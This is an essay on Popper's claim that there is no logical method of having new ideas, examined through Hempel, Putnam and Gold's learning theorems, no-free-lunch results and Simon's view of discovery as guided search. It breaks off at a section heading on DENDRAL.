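# Can scientific discovery be done by algorithm? Popper's claim and the programs that tested it

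## What Popper claimed about new ideas, 1934 to 1963

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was an Austrian-born philosopher of science who spent most of his career in London. His first book, *Logik der Forschung*, was published in Vienna in 1934 and in English in 1959 as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. The English title is a little misleading, because Popper argued in the book that scientists have a method for testing theories but none for thinking them up. Most philosophers of science agreed with him for decades, which seemed to rule out discovery by machine. From the 1960s on, researchers nonetheless wrote programs intended to make discoveries. How strongly the programs count as evidence against his claim depends on what he denied, and his wording allows more than one reading.

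A *conjecture*, or hypothesis, is a proposed general statement that is testable and goes beyond the data. "All swans are white" is a conjecture for anyone who has seen only some swans. An *algorithm* is a procedure whose every step follows fixed rules, so that a machine can carry it out, such as long multiplication. A *heuristic* is a rule that shortens a search on average but does not guarantee success, such as a chess player's habit of looking at captures first. *Induction* is inference from observed cases to a general law or to unobserved cases. In *The Problem of Induction*, the opening sections of his book, Popper (1959) used the word for the step from singular statements, such as reports of experiments, to universal ones.

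### Having an idea and having reasons for it

In 1846 childbed fever killed 11.4 per cent of the mothers in the First Maternity Division of the Vienna General Hospital. Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician there, had already tried several explanations when a student's scalpel pricked a colleague's finger at an autopsy and the colleague died with the same symptoms. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying infectious matter from the dissecting room on their hands, and ordered them to wash in chlorinated lime. In 1848 the death rate was 1.27 per cent. The philosopher Carl Hempel tells the story at length in *Scientific Inquiry*, a chapter of his 1966 introduction to the philosophy of science, because it separates the source of the idea, an accident, from the reason to believe it, the fall in deaths. That fall would be just as good a reason if Semmelweis had dreamt the idea.

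In 1934 Popper distinguished how an idea arises from the grounds for accepting it. How a musical theme, a dramatic conflict or a scientific theory occurs to somebody was, for him, a question for empirical psychology, and the logic of knowledge began only once there was a statement to examine. Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938) gave the two sides their standard names, the *context of discovery* and the *context of justification*. Reichenbach's own version was more complicated, but most later writers use the terms this way. The distinction had a long history before it was named, as Alan Richardson notes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*.

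As Popper described it, testing is entirely deductive. The scientist draws consequences from the conjecture, checks that they are consistent with one another, asks whether the theory has empirical content and would improve on its rivals, and then compares its predictions with experiment. If the theory implies that deaths will fall, and they do not, it follows logically that the theory is false. Semmelweis rejected one popular explanation this way. Some people thought the women fell ill from fright when they saw the priest on his way to the dying, with an attendant ringing a bell. Semmelweis had the priest come silently by another route, and deaths did not fall.

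A successful prediction does not show that a theory is true. Semmelweis at first blamed childbed fever on matter from corpses alone, and deaths fell after hand-washing, as he had predicted. Later he and his associates examined a woman with a festering cancer and then, after only routine washing, twelve others, of whom eleven died. His theory had passed its test, but it was wrong that only matter from corpses caused the disease. Popper called a theory that has survived severe tests "corroborated", and he denied that corroboration makes it true or even probable.

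According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Discovery*, philosophers came to treat the separation between the contexts of discovery and justification as the boundary of their field. They studied justification and left discovery to psychologists and sociologists. Their interest in discovery began to revive only in the 1970s.

### The older hope of a method

Earlier writers on method had wanted a single procedure that would both find the truth and secure it. In his *Novum Organum* (1620), the English statesman and philosopher Francis Bacon told investigators to collect instances of a phenomenon in tables, evaluate the tables, and refine the first results by further experiments until the underlying "form" emerged. John Stuart Mill had a similar ambition for the canons of experimental inquiry in his *System of Logic* (1843). By Mill's method of agreement, for instance,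 one compares cases in which the phenomenon occurs, and if they have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is its cause or its effect. Mill called this a "mode of discovering and proving laws of nature", a phrase that David Miller picks out in *Machine Guessing* because it combines invention and evaluation in one rule.

William Whewell, a Cambridge philosopher and historian of science who often disagreed with Mill, thought no rules could guarantee discovery. In the 1847 edition of *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences*, his table of contents lists "Rules cannot teach Discovery", followed by "But are not useless". He wrote that discovery depends on some happy thought whose origin we cannot trace, and that "No maxims can be given which inevitably lead to discovery." Eleven years later, in *Novum Organon Renovatum*, he remarked that Bacon had hoped for an instrument with which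 anyone could construct truths, as anyone can draw an exact circle with compasses.

Whewell denied that any maxims lead "inevitably" to discovery. This leaves room for methods that help, and he recommended several, including the method of least squares for deriving a law from imperfect measurements. He also thought that accidents lead to discoveries only when the discoverer is prepared, and compared the accident to a spark that fires a gun already loaded and pointed. But he went further in one of his aphorisms, claiming that discoverers succeed by framing several guesses and selecting the right one, and that a supply of suitable guesses "cannot be constructed by rule". A person can accept the remark about maxims and still reject the aphorism.

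### Three claims in one sentence

In an often-quoted sentence from section 2 of his 1934 book, Popper wrote that there is "no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas". He added that nobody can logically reconstruct the process either, and that every discovery contains "an irrational element", or a creative intuition in the sense of the French philosopher Henri Bergson. He cited Einstein, who had said that no logical path leads to the most universal laws of physics. Popper introduced all this as his view "for what it is worth", and he stated it more as an opinion than as the conclusion of an argument.

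At least three different claims can hide in that sentence:

- The *no-guarantee claim*: no procedure is certain to yield a true theory.
- The *no-derivation claim*: no rule leads from data alone to a theory, without assumptions that are themselves guesses.
- The *no-procedure claim*: no mechanical procedure can produce good new conjectures.

Different evidence would refute each of the three claims. A century of brilliant discoveries by a program would not refute the no-guarantee claim, because a record of success is not a guarantee. A discovery by machine counts against the no-derivation claim only if the makers put no guesses of their own into the program. The no-procedure claim is much more open to refutation, since one program that regularly produced good new conjectures would refute it. The conjectures must be good because a machine that prints every sentence of a language in order of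 length will eventually print any theory that language can state, along with a great deal of nonsense, and nobody would call this a method of discovery.

Popper plainly held the no-guarantee claim. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), a collection whose first chapter is a 1953 lecture, he wrote that no rule can guarantee that a generalization from true observations is true, however often the observations are repeated. He thought the success of science depends instead on "luck, ingenuity", and the deductive rules of criticism. He also argued from history that if logic could show that the search for knowledge is likely to succeed, it would be hard to understand why success has been so rare. He objected on similar grounds to Kant, whose explanation of how knowledge is possible implied that the search for it could not fail.

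### Why data alone do not yield a theory

Popper's most careful arguments support the no-derivation claim. One of them is logical and comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. To draw a conclusion about all swans from the swans we have seen, we need a principle that justifies the inference. That principle cannot be a truth of logic, because then induction would be deduction, so it must be a general statement about the world. If we believe it because of experience, we have used induction to support it and need a second principle to justify that, and so on without end. Kant tried to stop the regress by declaring the principle valid prior to all experience, but Popper thought he failed. Popper also thought it did not help to claim only that theories are probable, because a rule that assigns them probabilities needs justification just as much.

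This regress concerns what justifies a theory, and leaves open whether people in fact arrive at theories by generalizing from repeated experience. Popper's second argument addressed that question. No two events are alike in every respect, so one event repeats another only from some point of view. Popper borrowed an example from an experimenter named Bäge, who held a lighted cigarette near the noses of young puppies. They sniffed once and fled, and some days later they bounded away sneezing from a rolled piece of white paper. For the puppies, the paper was a repetition of the cigarette. Popper argued that experience of repetitions cannot have taught them to group things in that way, because without some such grouping nothing would have counted as a repetition.

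The same holds for scientists. Popper once began a lecture to physics students in Vienna by telling them to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Popper argued that observation needs a problem and a point of view, and that description needs words that already sort things into kinds. His answer to whether the hypothesis or the observation comes first was "An earlier kind of hypothesis". The earliest hypotheses are inborn expectations, which can be wrong. A newborn child "expects" to be fed, for example, but its parents may abandon it.

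Popper's argument is strong. It shows that a theory needs something besides data, but not that this must be human intuition, so it leaves open whether a machine could supply it. In the same lecture, Popper had no doubt that people could build an "induction machine" for a simplified world, provided that its makers first decided what counts as similar there.

### Did Popper rule out a procedure?

The best evidence that Popper denied there is a method of discovery is his preface to *Realism and the Aim of Science* (Popper 1982), which he had read to colleagues at Stanford in November 1956. He told them that he usually began his lectures on scientific method by informing students that the subject does not exist, and that he ought to know, having been for a time its only professor in the British Commonwealth. He then said that there is no method for discovering a scientific theory, for establishing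 that a hypothesis is true, or for establishing that it is probable.

The item about discovery probably denies only a method of finding true theories, in which case Popper had not considered a machine that merely guesses well. The sentence leading up to the list describes the believers in method whom he is contradicting. Plato, Aristotle, Bacon, Descartes and Mill believed in a method of finding scientific *truth*; more sceptical successors asked only for a way to check a given hypothesis, and the most sceptical settled for probability. Popper was working down from the strongest of these hopes to the weakest, so he may not have minded if a later denial made an earlier one redundant. Taken by itself, though, the item sounds like the no-procedure claim, and the redundancy is a reason to read it that way. A method known to produce only true theories would also verify them, so denying verification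 already rules out a guaranteed method of discovery. If the item on discovery is to add anything, it must deny more than a guarantee.

Other passages suggest that he could have accepted such a machine. In the 1953 lecture Popper asked how we jump from an observation statement to a *good* theory. He answered that we jump to any theory at all, test it, throw out bad theories and invent more. "Not everybody is able to do this; but there is no other way." This is a procedure, though it doesn't explain how we invent theories. He also said that the amoeba uses trial and error just as Einstein does. Einstein differs mainly in deliberately looking for his own errors. In an introduction added in 1982, Popper compared changes in knowledge to mutations. The changes come from inside, and information from outside only serves to eliminate. Mutations are blind and don't need genius, and a machine could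 imitate them.

Popper's texts firmly support the no-guarantee and no-derivation claims but leave the no-procedure claim open, because "logical method" can be read in two ways. His famous sentence states the no-derivation claim if a logical method is a valid inference from evidence to theory, and the no-procedure claim if it is any procedure that follows rules. His phrase "irrational element" encourages the second reading. Later writers have often treated the two claims as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a logic of discovery, in the narrow sense, as a set of general formal rules for mechanically deriving novel ideas from existing data, so a method must both be mechanical and work from existing data to qualify. Herbert Simon's 1973 objection, that discovery is a kind of problem solving, applies only to the no-procedure claim.

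Even Miller, a committed Popperian, takes two positions. He writes that conjectures are "not generated by any cognizable procedure", which is about as strong as the claim gets. But he also allows for good and bad rules for generating conjectures, and insists only that anyone who uses such a rule is guessing that it will work. This second position is the no-derivation claim again, and a programmer could accept it without changing the program.

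### Hempel's argument from new concepts

Hempel gave an argument, whereas Popper had mostly stated an opinion about procedures. Hempel considered whether induction could be a mechanical routine, like multiplying integers, that reaches its result in a finite number of predetermined steps. He observed that no general routine of this kind existed in 1966, since otherwise the causes of cancer would hardly still be unknown. He also argued that no one should expect such a routine, because scientific theories usually contain terms that do not occur in the descriptions of the data. Physicists, for example, describe their findings as spectra of gases, tracks in cloud chambers and quantities in chemical reactions, and then explain them with a theory about atoms, electrons and psi-functions. A rule of induction would have to produce these theoretical terms from data described without them.

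Hempel's example is the suction pump, which cannot lift water higher than about 34 feet. Galileo knew this but explained it wrongly. His pupil Torricelli proposed that we live at the bottom of a sea of air, whose weight pushes the water up the pump barrel. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so if Torricelli was right, the air should support a column of mercury slightly less than two and a half feet high. When he tried it, the column stood at about 30 inches. Hempel thought it obvious that no general rule, given Galileo's data on pumps, could have produced a hypothesis containing the concept of a sea of air.

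Hempel's argument shows that a rule needs a source of concepts other than the data. This gives the claim that theories cannot be derived from data a second support, independent of Popper's point about similarity. It is less obvious than Hempel thought that the source cannot itself be mechanical, and he offers little argument for this beyond the word "surely". Torricelli already knew about seas and the weight of water. A machine given the same concepts might conceivably apply them to air as he did, although its makers would have done some of the work by supplying them.

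Hempel conceded that a mechanical routine can sometimes produce a general hypothesis. Given the length of a copper rod at several temperatures, for example, a fixed rule of curve fitting will draw a curve that relates the two. But the hypothesis contains no new terms, and a person must first decide which variables to relate. The routine works for the rod only because someone has already assumed that length depends on temperature alone. The same routine fails for nitrogen in a cylinder under a movable piston, because the volume of a gas depends on its pressure too.

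Hempel thought the same was true of mathematics. From "the Moon has no atmosphere", the rules of deduction permit the conclusion "the Moon has no atmosphere, or gold is denser than silver", and endlessly many others of the same form, but they do not indicate which conclusions are worth having. He thought that finding a fruitful theorem takes guesswork, and so does finding its proof. In his view, only the checking of a finished proof could be left entirely to a machine, and he called it "a purely mechanical task".

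## Whether a machine could learn laws: Popper's argument and the first theorems, 1953 to 1967

In 1966 Hempel accepted that a machine could check proofs, and could fit a curve once a person had chosen the variables. Popper had already gone further in a 1953 lecture. He imagined a machine that finds the laws of its own small world, had no doubt that someone could build it, and argued that it would not count against his view. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist Mark Gold proved theorems about machines of this kind.

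### A world of coloured counters

Popper used the machine to sum up his disagreement with Hume's psychology. Hume had held that people come to expect laws because repetition forms a habit in them. Popper objected, as the case of Bäge's puppies was meant to show, that a repetition can form a habit only in a creature that already treats the two events as alike. Earlier repetitions cannot explain why it does so, because the creature must have treated those events as alike too, and the same is true however far back one goes. Popper concluded that Hume had the order wrong, and that people notice repetitions because they look for regularities from the start. The argument establishes that some way of sorting events must come before any learning, but not how much must come first. A creature born able to recognize a few crude similarities might use them to learn finer ones, so most of its categories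 could still come from experience.

One objection to Popper's argument was that a machine could learn laws from repetition. Placed in a very simple world, such as a sequence of coloured counters, it could register repetitions and eventually print the laws of succession that hold there. If a machine can learn this way, nothing in logic prevents people from doing the same. Popper replied that the machine's architects must first decide what its world consists of, which things in it count as similar or equal, and what kinds of law the machine can find. In doing so, they solve the problem of similarity for it and give it "inborn" principles of selection, like an animal's, that do not come from repetition.

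Popper also gave a more detailed example, in which a ball an inch across appears every second at the end of a pipe, rolls down a groove and drops into a hole. The balls are steel or brass and come in several colours, and the machine's makers can choose any law for this universe. Steel balls might always come in threes, or every hundred steel balls might include 10 blue, 20 green, 30 red and 40 yellow ones. The machine has a magnetic needle to detect steel, a colour detector and some counting devices. The simplest version calculates how often each property has appeared and updates the figures after every ball. A slightly better version does the same for successive pairs and triplets, and so can find that steel comes in threes. The makers adjust the machine to the kind of law that holds in its world but do not supply the law itself. If they change the law, the machine will in time find the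 new one.

Popper thought a still more advanced model could frame hypotheses and test them, though he called the problem of how it might do so interesting but difficult and did not pursue it. This was a considerable concession, because such a machine would be a mechanical procedure for producing conjectures, some of them good in its small world. It counts against attributing the no-procedure claim to him. He did deny that anyone can find out by induction whether the world is suitable for induction. He had devised a game, "Red or Blue", whose results would defeat the frequency-counting machine with a probability as near to certainty as one likes. The machine does well with the balls only because its makers put it in a world where frequencies are stable.

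Popper called what the makers supply a "framework". A program's *built-in framework* consists of the variables it works with, the similarities that count, the measure of success, and the *hypothesis space*, the set of all hypotheses the program can express and consider. Popper thought that by fixing all this, the makers had already answered the more important and difficult questions. That is fair for the ball machine but disputed for later programs such as BACON, which searched tables of measurements for laws. The philosopher Donald Gillies later argued that learning programs refute Popper.

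### Conjecture and refutation from a list

The simplest way to equip a machine with hypotheses is to give it a list of them, perhaps ordered from the simplest to the most complicated. In a 1967 paper on how a learner could work out a language from examples, Gold analysed a method of this kind called *identification by enumeration*. The machine conjectures the first hypothesis on the list that fits all the observations so far, and uses it to predict the next observation. When an observation refutes the conjecture, the machine moves down the list to the next hypothesis that fits.

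Suppose that the counters arrive in the order red, red, blue, red, red, blue, and that the list begins with these five laws:

| Place | Law | First six counters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every counter is red | R R R R R R | Fails at counter 3 |
| 2 | Every counter is blue | B B B B B B | Fails at counter 1 |
| 3 | Colours alternate, red first | R B R B R B | Fails at counter 2 |
| 4 | Colours alternate, blue first | B R B R B R | Fails at counter 1 |
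| 5 | Every third counter is blue, the rest red | R R B R R B | Fits |

The machine starts with the first law and keeps it until the third counter refutes it. The machine then checks the next three laws against the counters already seen, rejects them all, and adopts the fifth. As long as the pattern continues, it makes no more mistakes.

This is Popper's method of conjecture and refutation, except that the machine takes its next conjecture from a list instead of inventing it. The makers need not have thought of the law the machine ends up with, because they can supply a rule that generates an infinite list. A short program, for example, can print every repeating pattern of red and blue in order of length. So the result may be new to them, although it was always in the hypothesis space they chose.

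The method always succeeds if the true law is on the list, at place *k* for example. Each of the *k* − 1 laws above it either predicts exactly the same counters, and so is equally true, or makes a wrong prediction somewhere, and the machine drops it then, if not before. After at most *k* − 1 refutations, the machine holds a true law, which no later counter can refute. Gold called this kind of success *identification in the limit*.

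However, nobody can tell when the machine has found the true law. Suppose the true law is the fortieth on the list, "every third counter is blue up to counter 100, and all later ones are red". The machine will adopt the fifth law after counter 3, make 98 correct predictions in a row, and go wrong at counter 102. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) borrows William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. Gold's guarantee therefore depends on the truth being on the list, which nobody can check from the data, so it does not refute the no-guarantee claim.

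Even so, the result gives a reason Popper did not have for making bold conjectures. The encyclopedia compares two ornithologists who want to know whether all ravens are black. One refuses to go beyond the evidence and so, if all ravens are black, never answers the question. The other conjectures that all are black on seeing the first black raven, drops the conjecture if a white one turns up, and so ends with the right answer in either case.

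The list can be in any order that puts only finitely many hypotheses ahead of each one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain time and blue otherwise. There is one such predicate for each choice of time. A machine that tries every grue hypothesis before "all emeralds are green" will never reach the latter, because infinitely many hypotheses are ahead of it.

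Refutation is not always enough, either. Take the hypotheses "all but finitely many swans are white" and "all but finitely many swans are black", and assume that one of them is true. No finite number of swans refutes either, so a machine that waits for a refutation keeps its first conjecture for ever. A machine can instead switch to the rival whenever more than 70 per cent of the swans seen so far have the rival's colour. Popper would have replied, correctly, that neither hypothesis is falsifiable, but this machine still converges on the true one.

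The greatest weakness of enumeration is the time it takes. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> strings of 100 binary digits. If the true law takes 100 digits to write down and the list runs in order of length, a machine that checks a billion laws a second may need 40 trillion years to reach it. Enumeration is mechanical and eventually reaches a good conjecture, but it is far too slow to be a useful method of discovery.

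### A sequence that defeats the predictor

No program can list every law that a machine could compute, so the makers cannot meet Gold's condition with such a list. Given any list, one can build a new sequence whose first counter is the opposite colour to the first counter of law 1, whose second is the opposite colour to the second counter of law 2, and so on. For the five laws in the table, this gives blue, red, blue, blue, blue. The new sequence differs from every law on the list, and any machine that can compute the list can also compute the sequence. Mathematicians call this a *diagonal argument* because it runs down the diagonal of the table.

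Putnam had used such an argument in 1963 against learning machines in general, including those that do not work from a list. He was attacking Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formula for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam treated such a formula as the design for a learning machine. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs his case from two demands on the machine. First, it should detect any computable pattern. If the pattern goes on long enough, the machine's probability for the next instance should rise above one half and stay there. Second, a computer should be able to work out the machine's probabilities.

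No machine meets both demands. For any machine that meets the second, we can build an endless sequence of counters on which it fails the first. If the machine gives the first counter a probability above one half of being red, we make that counter blue, and otherwise we make it red. We show the machine the result and choose each later counter by the same rule. The sequence is computable because the machine's probabilities are, but the machine never gives more than one half to the colour that comes next. If the machine names a colour each time instead of giving probabilities, the same method makes it wrong every time.

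Suppose a machine predicts whichever colour it has seen more often, and red if there is a tie. It begins with red, so the first counter is blue. It then predicts blue, so the second is red. Now there is a tie, so it predicts red, and the third is blue. The sequence that defeats this machine is a simple pattern, alternating blue and red endlessly. The makers can add a test for alternation, but another sequence will defeat the improved machine, and the same is true of every later model.

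For each machine, the theorem gives a computable pattern that the machine fails to learn. Another machine can learn that pattern, because the program that computes a sequence also predicts it perfectly. The theorem also has little bearing on how well a machine does with the sequences it is actually given. The sequence that defeats a machine depends at every step on the machine's last prediction, and such dependence is rare outside games and markets.

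The impossibility depends on what counts as learning. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* sets out two results that the mathematician Karlis Podnieks proved in the 1970s. No machine can learn every computable sequence if learning means making only finitely many mistakes, but one can if it means that the rate of mistakes falls to zero. After *n* counters, this machine considers roughly the first log<sub>2</sub> *n* programs in a fixed numbering, runs them side by side, and copies the next prediction of one that has reproduced all the counters so far. It never again uses a program that led it into a mistake, so it makes only about 20 wrong predictions in the first million counters. On some inputs it computes for ever and predicts nothing, which is why Putnam's recipe does not work on it.

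Belot's paper also describes a task that suits a machine without a list. All possible programs are numbered, and a sequence is called self-describing if it opens with some number of red counters followed by a blue one, and the program with that number computes the whole sequence. A machine can predict red until the first blue counter, count the reds, and run the program with that number. It makes one mistake on each self-describing sequence. No machine that works by enumeration learns them all. The method works only on sequences that encode their own law in the right code, and the machine's makers had to assume both the code and that the sequences contained it. It therefore does not get from data alone to a law, and does not refute the no-derivation claim.

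### Where the hypotheses come from

Carnap rejected Putnam's first demand. Putnam's example was a law by which the prime-numbered places in a sequence (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) are red. Carnap answered, as Sterkenburg reports, that "no physicist would seriously consider" such a law, and proposed to admit only laws in which the colour of each place depends on the colours of a fixed number of places just before it. Putnam replied in effect that scientists could establish the prime-number law if it were true, so a faithful account of their methods must allow for it. They disagreed about what the hypothesis space should contain, a decision that Popper had assigned to the architects of his machine.

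Putnam then argued that a different method is not limited by his theorem. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and the method accepts the earliest proposal that is consistent with the data. If anyone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, the method will eventually accept it and keep it. This is Gold's procedure, except that the list of hypotheses comes from outside. Putnam saw this difference as an advantage. If Carnap were right, he wrote, "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)", which he considered absurd.

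Sterkenburg's criticism seems decisive. If the outside supply includes every computable hypothesis, then no program can generate it, by the diagonal argument for lists. If it leaves some out, the method has the same defect as Carnap's. Putnam's method passes the test only because he does not count the hardest part, inventing hypotheses, as part of the method. Carnap could do the same, since a probability formula can also take its hypotheses from outside. Putnam had in effect reintroduced Popper's division between having ideas and testing them, and assumed without argument that a machine could not have the ideas.

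In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff tried to keep the universal machine by giving up full computability. His system, which Leonid Levin later made precise, in effect weighs all programs that might have produced the data, and it converges on every computable pattern. But no program can calculate the system's probabilities to a known precision. A program can only approach them from below, without showing how close it has come. Sterkenburg argues that predictions lack even this weaker kind of computability, because a prediction is a conditional probability, and concludes that Solomonoff's system is not a universal learning machine either.

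This also bears on Reichenbach, who defended induction by arguing that if any method can find true statements about the future, induction will. Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, calls this defence "an act of desperation". It has some force for limiting frequencies, but it fails for computable learning machines. No such machine can learn whatever any other can, because each computable sequence has some machine that learns it and no single machine learns them all.

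### Counting the laws that still fit

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved related results about learning from a limited number of cases, now known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*. The theorems rest on counting possible laws. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the count with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. Each of these eight kinds of bowl may be tasty or not, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, possible laws of tastiness.

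Suppose someone has tried five of the eight kinds and disliked them all. The five results rule out every law that disagrees with them, which leaves 2<sup>3</sup>, or eight, laws. For any one of the three untried kinds, four of those laws make it tasty and four do not. A cautious learner will predict that all three are bad. This prediction is right about all three kinds under one of the eight laws, about two kinds under three laws, about one kind under three laws, and about none under one law. A contrary learner, who takes the five bad results as a sign that the other three kinds are tasty, has the same record. Averaged over the eight laws, each learner gets half the predictions right, and so does a learner using any other method.

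Wolpert's conclusion that all learning algorithms are equivalent follows only if one gives all 256 laws the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that doing so amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the bowls already tried then carry no information about the others. Nobody has a good reason to assume that. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), a preference for simple laws is sufficient for learning wherever the data have a simple structure. A learner cannot deduce from the five bowls that the laws of oatmeal are simple, and so has to assume it.

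The theorems still support a weaker claim, that no rule that takes only data as input learns well in every possible situation. Each such rule must have an *inductive bias*, a preference for some ways of going beyond the data over others. This is the best support for the no-derivation claim. Popper argued that a machine needs a framework because nothing counts as a repetition without one. Counting the laws leads to the same conclusion even when everyone agrees on the similarities, since the eight laws all use the same three features and still differ in their predictions for every untried bowl.

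Sterkenburg and Grünwald go a step further than Popper. Many standard learning methods have two inputs, the data and a *model*, meaning a set of hypotheses that a person has chosen. Some of these methods provably do as well as possible relative to any given model. So it is better to pick the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the known cases than the one with the most, but no such proof can show that the model was a good choice.

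Some writers hope to do without the assumptions. In *Is there any Need to Mention Induction?*, Thornton (2011) proposes to repair Popper's theory by replacing falsification with a search for efficient descriptions of the data already seen. In one example, five swans differ in size and behaviour but are all white. Listing their 20 attributes one by one conveys 2 bits per symbol, while describing all five as white swans of any size, flying or swimming, conveys about 3. The more efficient description also covers a medium-sized white swan in flight, which was not among the five, so it generalizes although nobody set out to generalize. But Thornton had already chosen size, colour, behaviour and type as the attributes to record, and concedes that the predictions come true only if the world is uniform.

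Norton attributes the difficulty to the idea that induction has universal formal rules. On what he calls a material conception, it has none, and Hume's problem in Popper's form does not arise. If Norton is right, Popper was wrong to reject induction altogether, but a machine still could not derive theories from data alone, because without universal rules it would need information about the subject before it could begin.

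### The same limits for people

These results apply to people as well as machines. A human taster who has tried five bowls of oatmeal faces the same eight possibilities as a computer. Putnam's argument applies directly to people if the way they predict is computable. If it is not, then for anyone with settled dispositions to predict red or blue, there is still a sequence that makes every prediction wrong, although perhaps not one that a computer could generate. The theorems also cover people who change their minds about which similarities matter, because a rule for revising a framework in the light of experience is part of how a learner gets from past observations to predictions.

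People learn in spite of this because they start with biases that suit the world they live in. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) claims that every scientist, "and in fact every person", continuously uses a bias towards simplicity and structure, whether or not they admit it. Popper would have objected to the word "induction" in the title but not to the point. He counted the expectation of finding regularities among our most important inborn expectations, and thought that it could fail. He wrote that it would be easy to construct an environment so chaotic that we could find no regularities in it, and that such an environment would be lethal.

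The theorems therefore don't support the no-procedure claim. If the lack of a universal learner ruled out discovery by machines, it would also rule out discovery by people, but Torricelli did think of the sea of air. To use Putnam's result against machines alone, one would have to show that human invention is not computable and that this helps people find true theories. Putnam showed neither. Sterkenburg asks how anyone would know whether the process by which people invent hypotheses is incomputable, and neither Popper nor Putnam gave a test in their writing on the subject.

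## Simon's answer and DENDRAL: discovery as guided search, 1965 to 1980

Putnam assumed that a machine could not invent the hypotheses his method would accept or reject. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American economist, psychologist and computer scientist, disagreed. In the 1950s he and Allen Newell had written programs that proved theorems of logic, and in 1966 he argued that scientific discovery is a form of problem solving. By then a group at Stanford University was building DENDRAL, a program that proposed structures for organic molecules. Its makers later called it the first application of artificial intelligence to a problem of scientific reasoning (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, *DENDRAL*, 1993).

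### A method for small ideas

Simon answered Popper directly in a short 1973 paper, *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?*, which he reprinted in 1977 (Simon, 1977). He began by joking that the English title of Popper's book did not match its contents, a problem the German title, meaning "the logic of research", does not have. In *Sobre la lógica del descubrimiento científico de Popper*, the philosopher Atocha Aliseda reconstructs his main argument that if there is no logical method of having new ideas, there is no logical method of having small new ideas either (Aliseda, 2004). Simon therefore set out to present methods of having small ones. He granted that his examples were modest discoveries, but thought they would show the process more clearly than grand ones.

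Simon used "logic of discovery" to mean a set of norms for judging the processes by which people or machines discover things. One such norm might be that one way of looking for a pattern usually takes fewer steps than another. A chess teacher can likewise recommend a way of choosing moves without promising a win. Simon thought that finding a law consists of recoding a set of data in a more compact form.

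Simon's model case was finding the pattern in a sequence of letters, such as A B M C D M E F M G H M. A program can start by looking for a letter that recurs at regular intervals, and it will find M in every third place. It then sets the Ms aside and compares the remaining letters using the two relations its makers gave it, "same" and "next in the alphabet". It finds that each letter is next after the one before it. The whole sequence reduces to a short rule, which is to go through the alphabet from A and write an M after every two letters. The rule is no longer for a thousand letters than for twelve, and the program finds it without trying every possible rule.

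Simon insisted that this task is separate from the problem of induction. Anyone can check whether the rule fits the twelve letters, and a person who is only looking for a pattern in them does not have to know whether the thirteenth letter will be I.

This separation is sound, but it makes the result smaller than it looks. A conjecture goes beyond the data, and the rule does that only when someone applies it to the thirteenth letter. A machine can easily take that step, because the rule already yields an I. It cannot supply a reason to trust the I, but Popper never required that of a method of discovery. His stronger point is about similarity. The program finds the pattern only because it was given alphabetical order. Without that order, it could find only the recurring M in the twelve letters.

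### What a heuristic buys

The simplest way for a machine to solve a problem is to *generate and test*, in which one process produces candidates and another discards those that fail. Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, note that this works in principle for any subject, but hardly ever works in practice if the generator tries everything.

Simon illustrated the difficulty with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. There are 100<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>20</sup>, combinations, so a burglar who tries them blindly will need about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> trials on average. At one trial a second, this would take more than a trillion years. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches the correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 trials each, and open the safe after about 500 trials, or a little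 over eight minutes.

The click shows that part of the solution is right before the whole is complete. A heuristic often does this less reliably, by indicating which partial solutions look promising. Simon's other source of guidance is past experience, since someone who has solved a similar problem can start with what worked then. Simon and Newell both got the word "heuristic" from the mathematician George Polya, whose *How to Solve It* appeared in 1945. In a memoir of Newell on the National Academy of Sciences website (2024), Simon defines it as "the art of guided search".

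Simon confined his claim to what he called well-structured problems, because a search needs something to search through. As Aliseda explains the term, a problem is well structured if it has a definite test for a solution and somebody can represent the starting point, the goal and all the steps between them. The letter sequences meet this condition. Darwin's problem did not, at least at first, and Simon and colleagues admit this when they ask what Darwin was seeking that was more definite than "a way of putting order into" confusing facts about species and fossils. They reply that a large, vague problem may break down into smaller, well-structured ones. That is a reasonable hope, but they give no procedure for breaking it down.

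They also distinguish *weak methods*, which need little knowledge of the subject, from *strong methods*, which are closely fitted to one subject. Experts mostly recognize what to do, while novices have to search. From this they conclude, oddly but plausibly, that revolutionary science resembles the work of novices, since nobody can have expert methods for an unexplored subject. Simon's own group therefore relied on weak methods, notably in BACON, a program that looked for laws in tables of measurements. DENDRAL's makers instead filled their program with knowledge of chemistry.

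### One molecule through DENDRAL

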